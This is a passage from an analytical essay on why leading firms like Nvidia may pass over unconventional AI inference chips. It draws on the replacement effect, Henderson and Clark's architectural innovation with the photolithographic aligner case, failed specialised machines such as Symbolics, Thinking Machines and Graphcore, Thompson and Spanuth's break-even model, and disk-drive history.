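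The replacement effect depends on what the new chip's buyers would have done without it. If they would have bought GPUs for the same work, much of the profit on the new chip replaces profit that Nvidia already had. If the chip opened a separate market of the same size as the one in the example, the monopolist would earn 625 there and keep its 400, so it would have as strong an incentive as any entrant. Cheaper inference probably has both effects. A company that runs a chatbot may move existing work from GPUs to the new chip, and may also start offering services that used to be too expensive.

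An established firm has another advantage if it can sell the old and new products side by side. Gilbert describes a model by Greenstein and Ramey in which every customer prefers the new product, but some will pay more for it than others. A monopolist can sell the new product to those customers and the old one to the rest, which may make the innovation worth more to it than to an entrant with only the new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* likewise finds that Arrow's ranking can reverse. In its model, a monopolist selling both products has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm competing against the old product exactly when the new product has the higher quality. Fast inference resembles this case because it can sell at a premium beside slower tokens from GPUs. The argument is weaker for a budget chip that would draw customers away from a more profitable one.

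Few inference chips are likely to be drastic innovations in Arrow's sense. The monopolist in the example charges 80 for a chip that costs it 60, so it can respond to an entrant offering a better deal by cutting its price. Nvidia could also cut its prices a long way and still cover its costs. A start-up's comparison with the current price of a GPU is therefore weak evidence of whether the GPU could still compete. A chip might also be drastic for one kind of work, such as very fast decode, but useless for training.

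The rival's chance of success, p, may change quickly. A start-up with only a paper design still has to produce a working chip, write software for it, find manufacturing capacity and persuade customers to switch. Each completed step raises p. A well-informed established firm could therefore sensibly ignore the design for years and then pay a high price for it within months, without changing its mind about the technology.

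### When the established firm is sold out

If a chipmaker can't make enough chips to meet demand, it loses little or nothing when a customer buys its inference chip instead of its GPU, because it can sell that GPU to another waiting customer.

Suppose the monopolist in the example could add five chips made by the new method at a cost of 50 each. If it has plenty of capacity, it already sells the 20 old chips that maximise its profit, so the new chips would replace five of them. It would save 10 on each, for a gain of 50. But if a shortage limits it to ten old chips, it sells those at 90 and earns 300. Adding the five new chips would lower the price to 85 but raise its profit to 425, a gain of 125, which is two and a half times the gain without the shortage.

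A shortage can also weaken the case for pre-emption. If an entrant sold those five chips, it would earn 175 and the established firm's profit would fall from 300 to 250. The established firm would pay up to 175 to have the chips itself, the same amount the entrant would earn from them. Both firms sell everything they can make, so the total number of chips and the price are the same whoever owns the five, and there is no extra monopoly profit to protect.

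All this assumes that the new chip doesn't use HBM, the scarce input for GPUs. Groq's design doesn't use it, so such chips could add to Nvidia's output unless they compete with GPUs for factory space. A chip like Etched's, which uses HBM, would take memory that could have gone into GPUs. Nvidia would then have to compare the profit per gigabyte from each product. It could also pre-empt rivals by buying the memory before they do.

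### Telling the account apart from disruption theory

Under both theories, a capable firm may refuse a product that it understands. The theories differ most over products that do not overlap with the firm's existing sales, such as the cheap processor for toys. Nvidia has no toy business to cannibalise, so the replacement effect gives it no reason to be slower than an entrant, but disruption theory implies that it would neglect this sort of product. Such products are an imperfect test of the two theories, because if good engineers are scarce, a firm may maximise its profit by keeping them on products that earn more.

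The opposite case is a chip that Nvidia's largest customers are asking for but that would replace GPUs at a lower profit. Disruption theory implies that Nvidia would respond promptly. The profit account implies that Nvidia would wait until a rival was close, and then hurry. Telling which happened would require knowing when customers began asking for the chip, when a rival first had a credible product, and when Nvidia committed engineers. Both theories imply that Nvidia would take up a premium chip for fast inference, because important customers want it and it can sell beside GPUs, so that case does less to distinguish them.

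How a firm uses technology it buys is also evidence of its motives. A firm worried about its old profits might buy a product and shelve it, but managers who see no worthwhile market for the product, as in disruption theory, would have no reason to do so. If the firm brings the product to market, it may still have bought the technology to keep a rival out, since the monopolist in the example would both outbid the entrant and use the cheaper method.

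The end of the memory shortage could provide another test. Once buyers no longer have to wait for GPUs, each inference chip that Nvidia sells is more likely to replace a GPU sale. If profit incentives drive Nvidia's choices, it should then become less keen on low-margin inference chips wherever rivals are weak, even if its customers want them as much as before. The test would still have to separate the replacement effect from pre-emption and from differences in development cost, as Igami (2013) tried to do for disk drives in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*.

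## Organisational knowledge: when the parts are familiar and the arrangement is new

Xerox's experience with small copiers suggests that a leading firm can't always build a new product when it wants to, although disruption theory and the profit account mostly assume it can. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) report that when rivals brought out smaller, more reliable machines in the mid-1970s, Xerox took almost eight years of false starts to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share in that time. Xerox had invented the core technologies of plain-paper copying, and the small machines required little new science. Weak incentives are a poor explanation for the delay, because Xerox kept trying.

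Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, management scholars at MIT and Harvard, attribute such failures to how a firm organises its knowledge of its product.

### Two kinds of knowledge

Henderson and Clark define a component as a physically distinct part of a product that performs a well-defined function and embodies a basic design idea, such as using an electric motor to supply power. Component knowledge covers these ideas and how to carry them out, while architectural knowledge covers how the components work together. An architectural innovation changes the links between components but keeps the design idea behind each one.

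Their classification has four types, which the table illustrates mostly with their example of a company that makes large ceiling fans.

| | Links between components stay the same | Links between components change |
|---|---|---|
| **Basic ideas stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **Basic ideas change** | Modular: a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone | Radical: central air conditioning |

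The portable fan has a blade, a motor and a control system, all of which the company knows well. But the motor is now in the room with the blade, so the designers have to work out again how motor size, blade size and airflow affect one another. A change in one component, often in its size, may trigger the wider rearrangement. Henderson and Clark treat the four types of innovation as matters of degree, so a real case may fall between them.

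### How a firm comes to mirror its product

Firms in a young industry try many arrangements. Early cars ran on petrol, steam or electricity, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once most of the industry settles on one arrangement, known as a dominant design, engineers stop reconsidering it and concentrate on improving the parts.

Knowledge of the arrangement then becomes routine. The fan company sets up a motor group and a blade group, which meet weekly because each affects the other's work. The controller's designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque but not its materials. When someone asks for a quieter fan, the engineers look first at the motor and its housing, because that has worked before. Henderson and Clark call these habits communication channels, information filters and problem-solving strategies. The habits save effort because nobody has to think about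 them, which also makes it hard to notice when they are out of date.

A radical innovation makes it obvious that the firm lacks the necessary skills, but after an architectural one, the motor and blade groups still meet every week and may not realise that they are discussing the wrong things. In the 1970s a carmaker's engineers designed a bonnet in a new, thinner steel using their normal methods, which had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody knew quite why. In tests, the new bonnet shook with the engine's vibrations.

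An established firm that recognises the problem still has to learn the new arrangement and decide which of its old habits to keep while doing so. Entrants also have to learn the arrangement, but they can organise themselves around it from the start.

### Five generations of aligners

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, the machines that chipmakers use to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. An aligner holds a mask, which works like a stencil, over a wafer with a light-sensitive coating and shines light through it. The researchers collected research costs and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986. They also interviewed more than a hundred people and sent participants the resulting histories to correct.

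The basic ideas behind the light source, the lens, the alignment system and the mechanical parts hardly changed in that time, but the arrangement of these parts changed four times. The table gives shares of each generation's total sales up to 1986, when second-generation steppers were still new.

| Generation | New arrangement | Largest seller | Share of the previous generation's largest seller |
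|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | – |
| Proximity aligner | Small gap between mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Mirrors project the mask's image across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Separate alignment at each area, larger lenses | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

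Utterback (1993) wrote in *Radical Innovation* that no leader in one generation figured prominently in the next. This is a slight exaggeration, because Canon had 21 percent of scanner sales. The generations also followed one another less neatly than the table suggests. Perkin-Elmer entered with its scanner in 1974, before Canon's proximity aligner was in wide use, so the leaders it displaced were the makers of contact aligners.

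In nearly every case the established firm invested heavily in the next generation. Kasper Instruments, a small, profitable maker of contact aligners, even sold a machine with a proximity mode in 1973, years before Canon's proximity aligner succeeded, but customers rarely used that mode. In a contact aligner, the mechanism that sets the gap only has to separate the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so its accuracy barely matters. In a proximity aligner, it must hold the mask at exactly the right height and perfectly parallel to the wafer during the exposure. Its ability to do this depends as much on how it fits with the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper modified its old mechanism slightly and treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its range.

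When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their processing of the wafers, which had usually been the cause with contact aligners. A Kasper team later examined Canon's machine and called it "merely a copy" of their own. The team had judged it by the criteria for contact aligners and so overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981. It had other troubles, including repeated changes of top management and difficulty with high-volume manufacturing.

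GCA made a similar mistake about Nikon's stepper, which it also called a copy. Even after GCA recognised the threat, its engineers worked in departments organised by component, and few were responsible for the interactions between components that Nikon had improved. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how the individual parts of scanners and steppers would progress, but missed how better lenses and light-sensitive coatings would combine to favour steppers.

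### Spending too little, or getting too little for it

An established firm can lose to an entrant because it spends too little on a new technology or because its spending achieves too little. Suppose it spends $12 million for a 30 percent chance of a successful product, while an entrant spends $8 million for a 40 percent chance. Someone who saw only which firms succeeded might conclude that the established firm had underinvested to protect its old profits, even though it spent more than the entrant.

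Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used data from the aligner industry to separate these explanations. They are usually hard to tell apart because innovations with radical economic effects also tend to require a different kind of organisation. AcaWiki's summary of the paper notes that the aligner innovations were all economically incremental, although some were radical for the organisations developing them. Economic theory therefore predicted that established firms would invest more than entrants, and Henderson found that they did. But when established firms pursued the organisationally radical innovations, their research was significantly less productive than the entrants'.

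This supports part of the profit account, since established firms had the incentive to invest and acted on it. It also shows that a strong incentive may not be enough. The data cannot show whether established firms underinvest in drastic innovations, where Reinganum's model gives the entrant its clearest advantage.

*Disruption lies in the eyes of the beholder* finds that in industrial robotics, firms' abilities as well as their choices affected whether they survived. It also suggests that a change that disrupts a firm may make its skills obsolete. A single failure can therefore fit both Christensen's account and Henderson and Clark's.

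### Changes that make skills obsolete

In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson divided major technological changes into two groups. Competence-destroying changes "require new skills, abilities and knowledge", while competence-enhancing changes build on existing know-how (quoted in Rothaermel and Hill, 2005, *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*). They expected competence-destroying changes to attract more new firms and competence-enhancing changes to strengthen the leaders. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, reports that evidence from airlines, cement and minicomputers supported their basic hypotheses, although airlines had no competence-destroying change to study.

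An architectural innovation leaves some of a firm's knowledge useful and makes some of it obsolete. Kasper's knowledge of masks, lenses and light sources still applied to proximity aligners, which is partly why the company didn't notice that its knowledge of how to combine these components no longer applied.

A firm can survive when its engineering skills become obsolete if it has the right complementary assets, the other things it needs to profit from an invention. Rothaermel and Hill give the example of EMI, which invented the CAT scanner but lost the market to General Electric, a firm that hospitals already trusted for quality and service. Makers of mechanical calculators had no such protection, because electronic calculators needed no servicing and any office equipment shop could sell them. Rothaermel and Hill studied four industries over 26 years and found broad support for the idea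 that, when a new technology makes their skills obsolete, established firms do better if it needs specialised complementary assets than if it needs only assets that anyone can buy.

### A chip that runs to a timetable

What follows applies Henderson and Clark's idea to AI chips. It is not evidence about how Nvidia's engineers actually work.

A GPU's hardware schedules work while a program is running. Suppose a memory request takes 500 clock cycles, and each group of calculations has ten cycles of work before it needs more data. The GPU can keep its arithmetic units busy by holding about 50 groups ready and switching between them. It can tolerate some requests taking 480 cycles and others 600.

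In some unconventional chips, including Groq's, a compiler makes these decisions in advance. A compiler is a program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, and here it works out what every unit will do in every cycle. It has to start each transfer early enough for the data to arrive on time. That changes several links between the parts:

- **Compiler and processor.** A GPU's compiler can leave much of the timing to the hardware. The scheduling compiler has to know exactly how long every operation takes, so a hardware engineer who changes the timing of one unit also changes the compiler team's work.
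- **Compiler and memory.** GPUs have caches, small fast memories in which the hardware decides what to keep close at hand. Without them, the compiler has to choose a place for each piece of data, and it needs memory that responds in a predictable time. That is easier with SRAM on the chip than with HBM, where requests can delay one another. The choice of memory therefore affects what the compiler can plan, as well as speed and capacity.
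- **One chip and the next.** A large model needs many SRAM-based chips, so the compiler has to plan the messages between them too, and the network has to be as predictable as the memory.

Nvidia knows how to make arithmetic units, SRAM, compilers and networks, so most of the change is architectural. But moving scheduling from hardware to software is arguably a new basic idea, which would put the chip somewhere between architectural and radical innovation.

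A GPU company could misread such a chip the way Kasper misread Canon's aligner. Its engineers might compare memory capacity and total output per chip, where the design looks poor, and give little weight to predictable timing. If they tried to build one, they might deal with slow memory by giving the chip more groups of calculations to switch between, which works on GPUs but wouldn't help a chip with a fixed timetable.

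Nvidia may instead have understood the design perfectly well and thought the market was too small. Its internal assessments of Groq's chip would help settle the matter, as would a failed attempt to build something similar. In any case, Nvidia may be less vulnerable than Kasper was. It does so much of its own software work that its compiler and hardware teams probably have plenty of contact, and a firm can also hire an entrant's engineers when it acquires their design. Nvidia's customer relationships would still help it sell the chip, though CUDA, which it built for GPUs, would help less.

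### Hindsight

This account is easier to apply after a failure than before one. Almost any complicated product has some interaction between parts that the losing firm neglected, so a historian who knows the outcome can call the change architectural. Henderson and Clark did their interviews in 1987 and 1988, when the interviewees already knew which firms had won. They also chose the aligner industry partly because it offered several examples of architectural innovation, so their study can't show how often leading firms handle such changes well. Some do, and *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004) examines how some established firms survived them.

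The account predicts that a firm is most likely to misjudge a change when the parts look familiar, performance depends on interactions that used to matter little, and nobody in the firm is responsible for those interactions. Nvidia should therefore have little trouble with a new generation of high-bandwidth memory that fits its existing arrangement. It should also recognise that it lacks some of the skills to build Naveen Rao's proposed machine, which computes with the physical behaviour of silicon. It is most likely to misjudge the compiler-scheduled chip. Evidence that Nvidia had judged that chip accurately but misjudged the new memory would count against the account.

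Forecasts about lithography itself offer some support. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, examined why experts had been wrongly predicting the end of optical lithography since 1977. They relied on two standard formulas:

$$\text{resolution} = k\,\frac{\lambda}{A} \qquad\qquad \text{depth of focus} = 0.5\,\frac{\lambda}{A^2}$$

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, A (the numerical aperture) measures the size of the lens, and k depends on the manufacturing process. Resolution is the smallest detail the machine can print, so a lower figure is better. Depth of focus is the margin for error in the height of the wafer.

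Experts took the process constant k to be 1, which made the ratio of depth of focus to resolution 0.5/A, where A is the lens's numerical aperture. Chipmakers wanted this ratio to be at least 3, so A could be no more than 0.167. With the shortest wavelength that seemed practical, 0.24 microns, the smallest printable detail would be 1.44 microns.

The experts calculated the wrong limit from correct physics. Chipmakers learned to manage with a depth of focus equal to the resolution, which allowed an A of 0.5 and details of 0.48 microns. Better coatings and process control then reduced k to about 0.8 in production, which brings the detail size down to 0.38 microns. The experts had also assumed that the industry would keep using scanners, whose mirrors were hard to take beyond an A of 0.167, but the lenses in steppers could go further. They had partly mistaken a property of the existing arrangement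 for a physical limit, which is the kind of error Henderson and Clark's account predicts.

This mistake favoured the unconventional technologies. IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, which was supposed to replace optical lithography but had not done so by 1994. Henderson points out that if it had arrived on schedule, the same formula would have made the outcome look inevitable.

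Similar caution applies to arguments that GPUs are close to their limit in decode, because operators already have several ways around the cap in the earlier B200 example.

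## The case for passing over unconventional chips

A leading firm that waits avoids losses like IBM's on X-ray lithography. Waiting is also often fairly safe, because general-purpose machines have beaten most specialised ones and the inventor of a good design may need the leading firm's help to sell it.

### Specialised machines that lost

Lisp was a favourite programming language of AI researchers for decades. Symbolics, founded in 1980 by people from MIT's AI laboratory, sold computers with processors built for Lisp. A Lisp program constantly has to check what type of data it is handling. Symbolics' machines did this in hardware, while ordinary computers needed extra instructions for it.

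In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, explains why the company failed. Sun and Apollo began selling workstations with processors from companies like Intel and Motorola, and these processors kept getting faster and cheaper. New compilers ran Lisp on the workstations well enough for most purposes. Software companies avoided Symbolics because their customers wanted computers that could run other programs too, and only one, ICAD, ever made a product that needed a Symbolics machine. Symbolics' revenue rose until 1986, but it lost money from 1987 to 1989 and eventually went bankrupt. Weinreb also blames a backlash against AI around 1988, cuts in military research funding, feuding managers and expensive leases, so it is hard to say how much the workstations alone contributed to the failure.

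Thinking Machines, another offshoot of MIT, started in 1983. Its Connection Machine had 64,000 tiny processors that all carried out the same instruction at once. According to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995), the first model cost $5 million and could not run Fortran, the standard programming language for science, or do the arithmetic most scientists needed. The company sold seven, most of them with subsidies from DARPA, the American military's research agency. The second model, announced in 1986, fixed both faults by adding conventional arithmetic processors. Many early customers did most of their computing on the conventional processors and ignored the 64,000 that made the machine unusual.

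Rivals began to build supercomputers from smaller numbers of the cheap microprocessors used in workstations. Thinking Machines eventually did the same, because commercial processors were gaining speed much faster than custom ones, as the web history *connection machine* explains. But the company argued about the change for 18 months, and the new model it announced in 1991 was slower than the one before. The government ended the subsidies, and the company filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Taubes blames the failure on bad management. The executive who ran the company at the end believed it had still been three years ahead of the world in 1989.

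Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, belonged to the first wave of AI chip start-ups. Like Groq, it relied on memory on the processor chip, where it hoped to keep whole models. Its second chip, announced in July 2020, had 900 MB of this memory. Two months earlier OpenAI had described GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB at two bytes each, so a customer would have needed nearly 400 chips to hold it. Graphcore's chips could also use slower memory outside the processor, but that reduced their advantage. Investors valued the company at $2.8 billion in December 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million, and in 2024 SoftBank agreed to buy it for around $500 million. The rapid growth of models and the work of moving software from CUDA to Graphcore's own tools probably both hurt the company.

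Supercomputers offer a broader comparison than three well-known failures, which are too few to establish how often specialised machines lose. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) reports that until 2010 only a handful of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers used specialised processors. The share of machines joining the list with such processors then rose by about 3 percentage points a year.

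The GPU, Nvidia's main product, is the most common specialised processor in that comparison. It is more general than Groq's chip but more specialised than an ordinary computer's processor, which makes it the major exception to the rule that specialised chips lose. It had an unusual advantage because the video game market funded its development long before anyone used it for AI. Hooker (2020) notes in *The Hardware Lottery* that the neural-network chips of the 1980s and 1990s had no consumer market to support them.

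### When a specialised chip repays its cost

Thompson and Spanuth's model, which they presented in a working paper and published in an article of 2021, explains why sales volume matters so much. A buyer can spend the same money on one specialised chip or on a series of general ones, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if

$$S \ge \frac{(1+\lambda)^T - 1}{T\,\ln(1+\lambda)}, \qquad T = \frac{m}{2}\left(1 + \frac{F}{\kappa N}\right)$$

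where S is its speed relative to today's general chip and λ is the yearly improvement in general chips. T is the number of years for which the price of one specialised chip would keep the buyer in general ones. It depends on how long the buyer keeps each general chip (m), the fixed cost of developing the specialised one (F), the number sold (N) and the cost of making each chip (κ). The right-hand side of the inequality is the average speed of general chips over those T years, compared with today's.

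Thompson and Spanuth assume that a chip costs $50 to make, that fixed costs add another $50 to each general chip, and that buyers replace general chips every four years. Developing the specialised chip costs $30 million. If its maker sells 167,000, development adds $180 to the cost of each, for a total of $230. The same money buys 2.3 general chips, enough for about nine years. When general chips improve by 48 percent a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, their average speed over those nine years is about ten times today's, so a specialised chip must be about ten times as fast as today's general chip to break even.

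| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The lower rate, from 2008 to 2013, makes specialised chips viable for many more uses. The exact thresholds are less reliable. A chip that sold only 27,000 units would cost about $1,160, as much as 46 years' worth of general chips, and nobody keeps a chip that long. A data centre can also run general chips side by side, so if it buys everything today and uses it for four years, a chip that is twice as fast is worth at most twice the price, or $200. To be priced that low, the chip would have to sell 200,000 units.

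Very large speed-ups reduce the number of sales needed to justify the $30 million. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* describes a chip design for piecing together genomes that is up to 15,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor. With a speed-up that large, about 20 sales would be enough under the four-year comparison. Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold speed-up more realistic for the sort of work Google does on its TPUs.

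Customers also have to rewrite their software. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 a line, moving a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and moving one the size of Microsoft Office would cost around $500 million. Inference is cheaper to move than most computing, because a few operators run a few models for millions of users. Google didn't need outside buyers for its first TPU. In 2013 it calculated that three minutes of voice search per person per day would force it to double its data centres, so its own demand could cover a fixed cost that experts put in the tens of millions of dollars.

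According to Thompson and Spanuth, specialisation helps most when a calculation can run in parallel, follows a regular pattern, needs little access to memory and tolerates imprecise numbers. Inference meets most of these conditions, but its decode stage needs constant access to memory, a weakness that SRAM-based designs try to fix.

### How long a lead lasts

A chip can only reach these volumes while it is still better than the alternative. Suppose GPU performance per dollar doubles every two years, and a start-up sets out to build a chip with four times the performance per dollar of the GPUs now on sale. GPUs will catch up in four years. If development takes three years, the chip will be only about 1.4 times as good as the GPUs on sale at its launch, and it will lose that lead a year later.

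In general, the time left is

$$d\,\log_2 S - D$$

where d is the number of years in which GPUs double their performance per dollar, S the planned advantage over today's GPU and D the development time.

| Planned advantage over today's GPU | GPUs double every 2 years, 3 years' development | GPUs double every 2 years, 1 year's development | GPUs double every 4 years, 3 years' development |
|---|---|---|---|
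| 2 times | none | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 times | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
| 10 times | 3.6 years | 5.6 years | 10.3 years |

Three years is a fair guess for how long an AI chip takes to develop. Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2022), in *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends*, found that many companies had spent three or four years on their first AI chip and its software, and at least two or three on later versions. Hooker cites an estimate that hardware is worth building only if it will be used for more than three years. To get that much use from a chip that took three years to develop, a start-up would need to aim for an eightfold advantage.

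How fast GPUs improve at a task depends on whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits it. Ma and Patterson's figures for 2012 to 2022 imply that arithmetic speed doubled about every 1.6 years and memory bandwidth about every 2.4. These are speeds per GPU rather than per dollar, but by the same reasoning a fourfold lead in arithmetic would have lasted just over three years. Start-ups working on the memory problem would have had longer, because a fourfold lead in bandwidth would have lasted nearly five.

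The example also assumes that the start-up never improves its chip. It could keep pace by releasing new versions, but it would have to fund them from sales of a product that had one good year, or persuade investors to pay for them, whereas Nvidia funds its next GPU from sales of the last one.

The leading firm may spend less by waiting for a successful design to emerge than by developing every promising one itself. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of a specialised chip at about $80 million with the best manufacturing technology of 2018, so developing 20 designs would cost about $1.6 billion. If only one of them turns out to matter, waiting is cheaper as long as buying or copying that design, plus the sales lost in the meantime, costs the firm less than $1.6 billion. Developing only the favourite would cost about $80 million, but the firm may choose badly, as Intel did with its Itanium processor.

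### Why inventors sell

Whether an established chipmaker can safely wait depends on how much of the profit the inventor could keep without its help. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece examined why imitators so often earn more from an invention than the inventor does. He argued that the outcome depends on how easy the invention is to copy, whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as manufacturing and distribution. RC Cola, a small drinks company, introduced a diet cola before Coca-Cola and Pepsi, but both followed almost at once, and RC gained little from being first.

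Teece distinguished assets that suit many products from those tailored to a particular invention. An inventor can rent a general-purpose factory from any of several owners, so no one owner can demand much of the profit. But if the product depends on a specialised asset that few firms have, its owner can demand more. A chip start-up can hire engineers and rent design software fairly easily. Manufacturing capacity is scarcer, and a large base of tested software takes years to build. Nvidia has long-standing relationships with chip factories, server makers and data centres.

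By the same reasoning, Nvidia has much less protection from hyperscalers. Google already has the data centres, the programmers and the inference work, so it can use a new chip without anyone else's help.

Joshua Gans and Scott Stern developed Teece's argument in *The Product Market and the Market for Ideas* (2003). They treat a start-up as choosing between competing with established firms and selling to them, through a licence, a partnership or a takeover. Two conditions shape the choice:

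| | Established firms' assets add little | Established firms' assets add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Start-up can prevent copying** | It can choose either route, and may build its own business | It should usually sell the idea |
| **Start-up can't prevent copying** | It should compete, preferably where established firms won't notice | It should sell only to a firm with a reputation for paying inventors fairly |

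Selling an idea to an established firm saves money that the two sides can share. If a start-up would have to spend $300 million on software and a sales force that the established firm already has, the idea is worth $300 million more to the established firm than to the start-up, even before counting the benefit of avoiding competition. But a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and once it has seen the idea, it may no longer need to pay. Chip start-ups can partly get around this by letting a buyer test a finished chip without revealing the full design or the compiler's code.

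The leading firm can pass over a design early and still try to buy it later. It can let investors pay for twenty experiments, then make an offer for the one that works. The risk is that another company buys it first. Intel bought the AI start-up Nervana in 2016 for an estimated $408 million, and Meta took over a networking team from Graphcore in 2023. A hyperscaler that wants its own chips can also outbid a chipmaker if it expects to save enough on GPUs.

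A start-up may disappear as a competitor because its design was good enough for someone to buy, so we learn little about how many designs were worth having by counting the start-ups that survive.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker gives another reason to distrust the record. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be as good or better. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors were bad at large matrix multiplications. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field took deep networks seriously only after researchers began to run them on GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four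 GPUs.

Hooker's argument about algorithms also applies to chips. Researchers try models on GPUs and tend to keep the ones that run well there. A start-up's chip then has to run those models, and nobody tests it on the models that researchers abandoned because they ran badly on GPUs. Hooker gives the capsule network as an example of an idea that may have suffered this way. This type of image-recognition model runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs.

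So a chip that lost to GPUs may have been better for models that nobody developed, and its failure doesn't prove that its engineering was inferior. But as Hooker acknowledges, it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and not every failed machine was better suited to some other kind of model. The Connection Machine was built for AI and was massively parallel, as neural networks require, yet Hooker counts it among the machines designed for logic-based AI and poorly suited to neural networks.

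The objection is weaker against Nvidia's decision, because Nvidia earns money from the models customers run now and gains nothing from a chip that would have been excellent if AI had developed differently. Hooker's argument also counts against some entrants, because a chip that runs only transformers makes it even harder for researchers to try other architectures.

### Slower gains and faster design

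The case for waiting weakens if GPUs improve more slowly, models stop changing, or start-ups can design chips faster. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), a paper from Nvidia's research division, argues that all three are happening.

Advances in manufacturing now improve each new chip less. According to Sankaralingam, the move from 7-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing allowed about 1.7 times as many transistors in the same area, but the move to 3 nanometres allowed less than 1.5 times as many. New manufacturing generations used to arrive every 18 to 24 months and now take three to four years. If GPU performance per dollar doubled every four years as a result, the start-up in the earlier example would have five years of sales instead of one.

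That may not happen soon. Nvidia can also improve its GPUs by redesigning them and by storing numbers in fewer bits. The second method can't continue for long, because a 4-bit number can only be halved twice more. Entrants use the same factories and face the same slowdown. Thompson and Spanuth expected general-purpose processors to enter a vicious circle in which customers leave, less money is available for research and progress slows further. GPUs are in the opposite position for now, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue can pay for more research.

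The evidence on stability is mixed. Sankaralingam reasons that because training a leading model takes many months, chip designers can increasingly see what their chips will have to run. But a chip takes three years to develop, so months of notice are too short. Transformers have lasted since 2017, which favours a chip like Etched's, although developers keep revising details such as the KV cache.

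Faster design could matter more than either. Sankaralingam proposes a system in which language models suggest thousands of chip designs a week, test them in simulation and learn from data on chips already in use. Sankaralingam predicts that this will cut the time needed to design a chip's architecture from more than ten months to less than ten weeks, and that purely human architecture research will be obsolete within two years. In each of 165 trials, the system received a problem from a published paper with the solution removed. It found a workable answer in 95 percent of the trials and rediscovered the published one in about a third.

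Designing the architecture takes up only part of the three or four years in Reuther and colleagues' survey, which also include checking the design and writing the software. A factory then has to make the chip. AI can speed up the software work too, so a one-year development is conceivable, and that would give the start-up with a fourfold advantage three years of sales. But Nvidia can also use the new methods. Sankaralingam expects them to work much better with private knowledge of past chips and data from chips in use, and Nvidia has more of both than any start-up.

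Sankaralingam's account fits less well with the idea that leading firms pass over designs for good reasons. From 2017 to 2024, every major chip company sold one kind of chip for both prefill and decode, although separate designs could have produced 1.8 to 2.5 times as much output. Simple calculations would have shown this years earlier. Sankaralingam blames commercial pressure to sell a single product and a habit of refining what already worked, while academics, who might have asked whether separate designs would do better, lacked data on how customers used the chips.

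Long lead times are a weaker reason for Nvidia to have passed over separate prefill and decode chips than for investors to pass over a start-up. A twofold advantage would vanish before a start-up could finish its first chip, but Nvidia could have kept that advantage by combining the separate designs with the improvements in each new GPU generation. Nvidia's choice looks easier in hindsight than it was, since few customers needed a chip for chatbots until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

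## Did established disk-drive makers fail, and why?

The disk-drive industry allows a better test than most because its records include the companies that failed. From 1977 to 1999, the annual DISK/TREND Reports listed the world's makers of hard disk drives and the drives they had shipped or announced. Christensen used these reports to develop disruption theory, and later researchers used them to check it.

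### Three moves to a smaller drive

A hard drive stores data on spinning disks, and the industry named each generation after the disk's diameter. A smaller drive held less than the larger ones already on sale and usually cost more per megabyte, but it fitted into smaller computers. The first 8-inch drives held 10 to 40 megabytes, while the mainframe makers that bought 14-inch drives wanted 300 to 400. *The Innovator's Dilemma* describes what happened each time the size changed.

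| New size | First main use | Firms that led | What makers of the previous size did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, from 1978 | Minicomputers | Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam, Quantum | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never launched one, and the rest were about two years late |
| 5.25-inch, from 1980 | Desktop computers | Seagate, then other start-ups | Of the four 8-inch leaders, only Micropolis became an important maker |
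| 3.5-inch, from about 1983 | Portable and small desktop computers | Rodime first, then Conner | Seagate, the 5.25-inch leader, waited until 1988 |

Christensen counted 17 firms in the disk-drive industry in 1976. By 1995, all of them except IBM's drive business had failed or been acquired. Another 129 firms entered during those years, and 109 of them also failed. That is 94 percent of the established firms and 84 percent of the entrants, which had less time in which to fail. Disk drives were a risky business for everyone, so these totals don't show that established firms were unusually bad at it.

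Christensen counted a disk-drive entrant as successful if it ever reached $100 million in yearly sales. By that measure, 37 percent of firms that entered markets less than two years old succeeded, compared with 6 percent of those that entered established markets.

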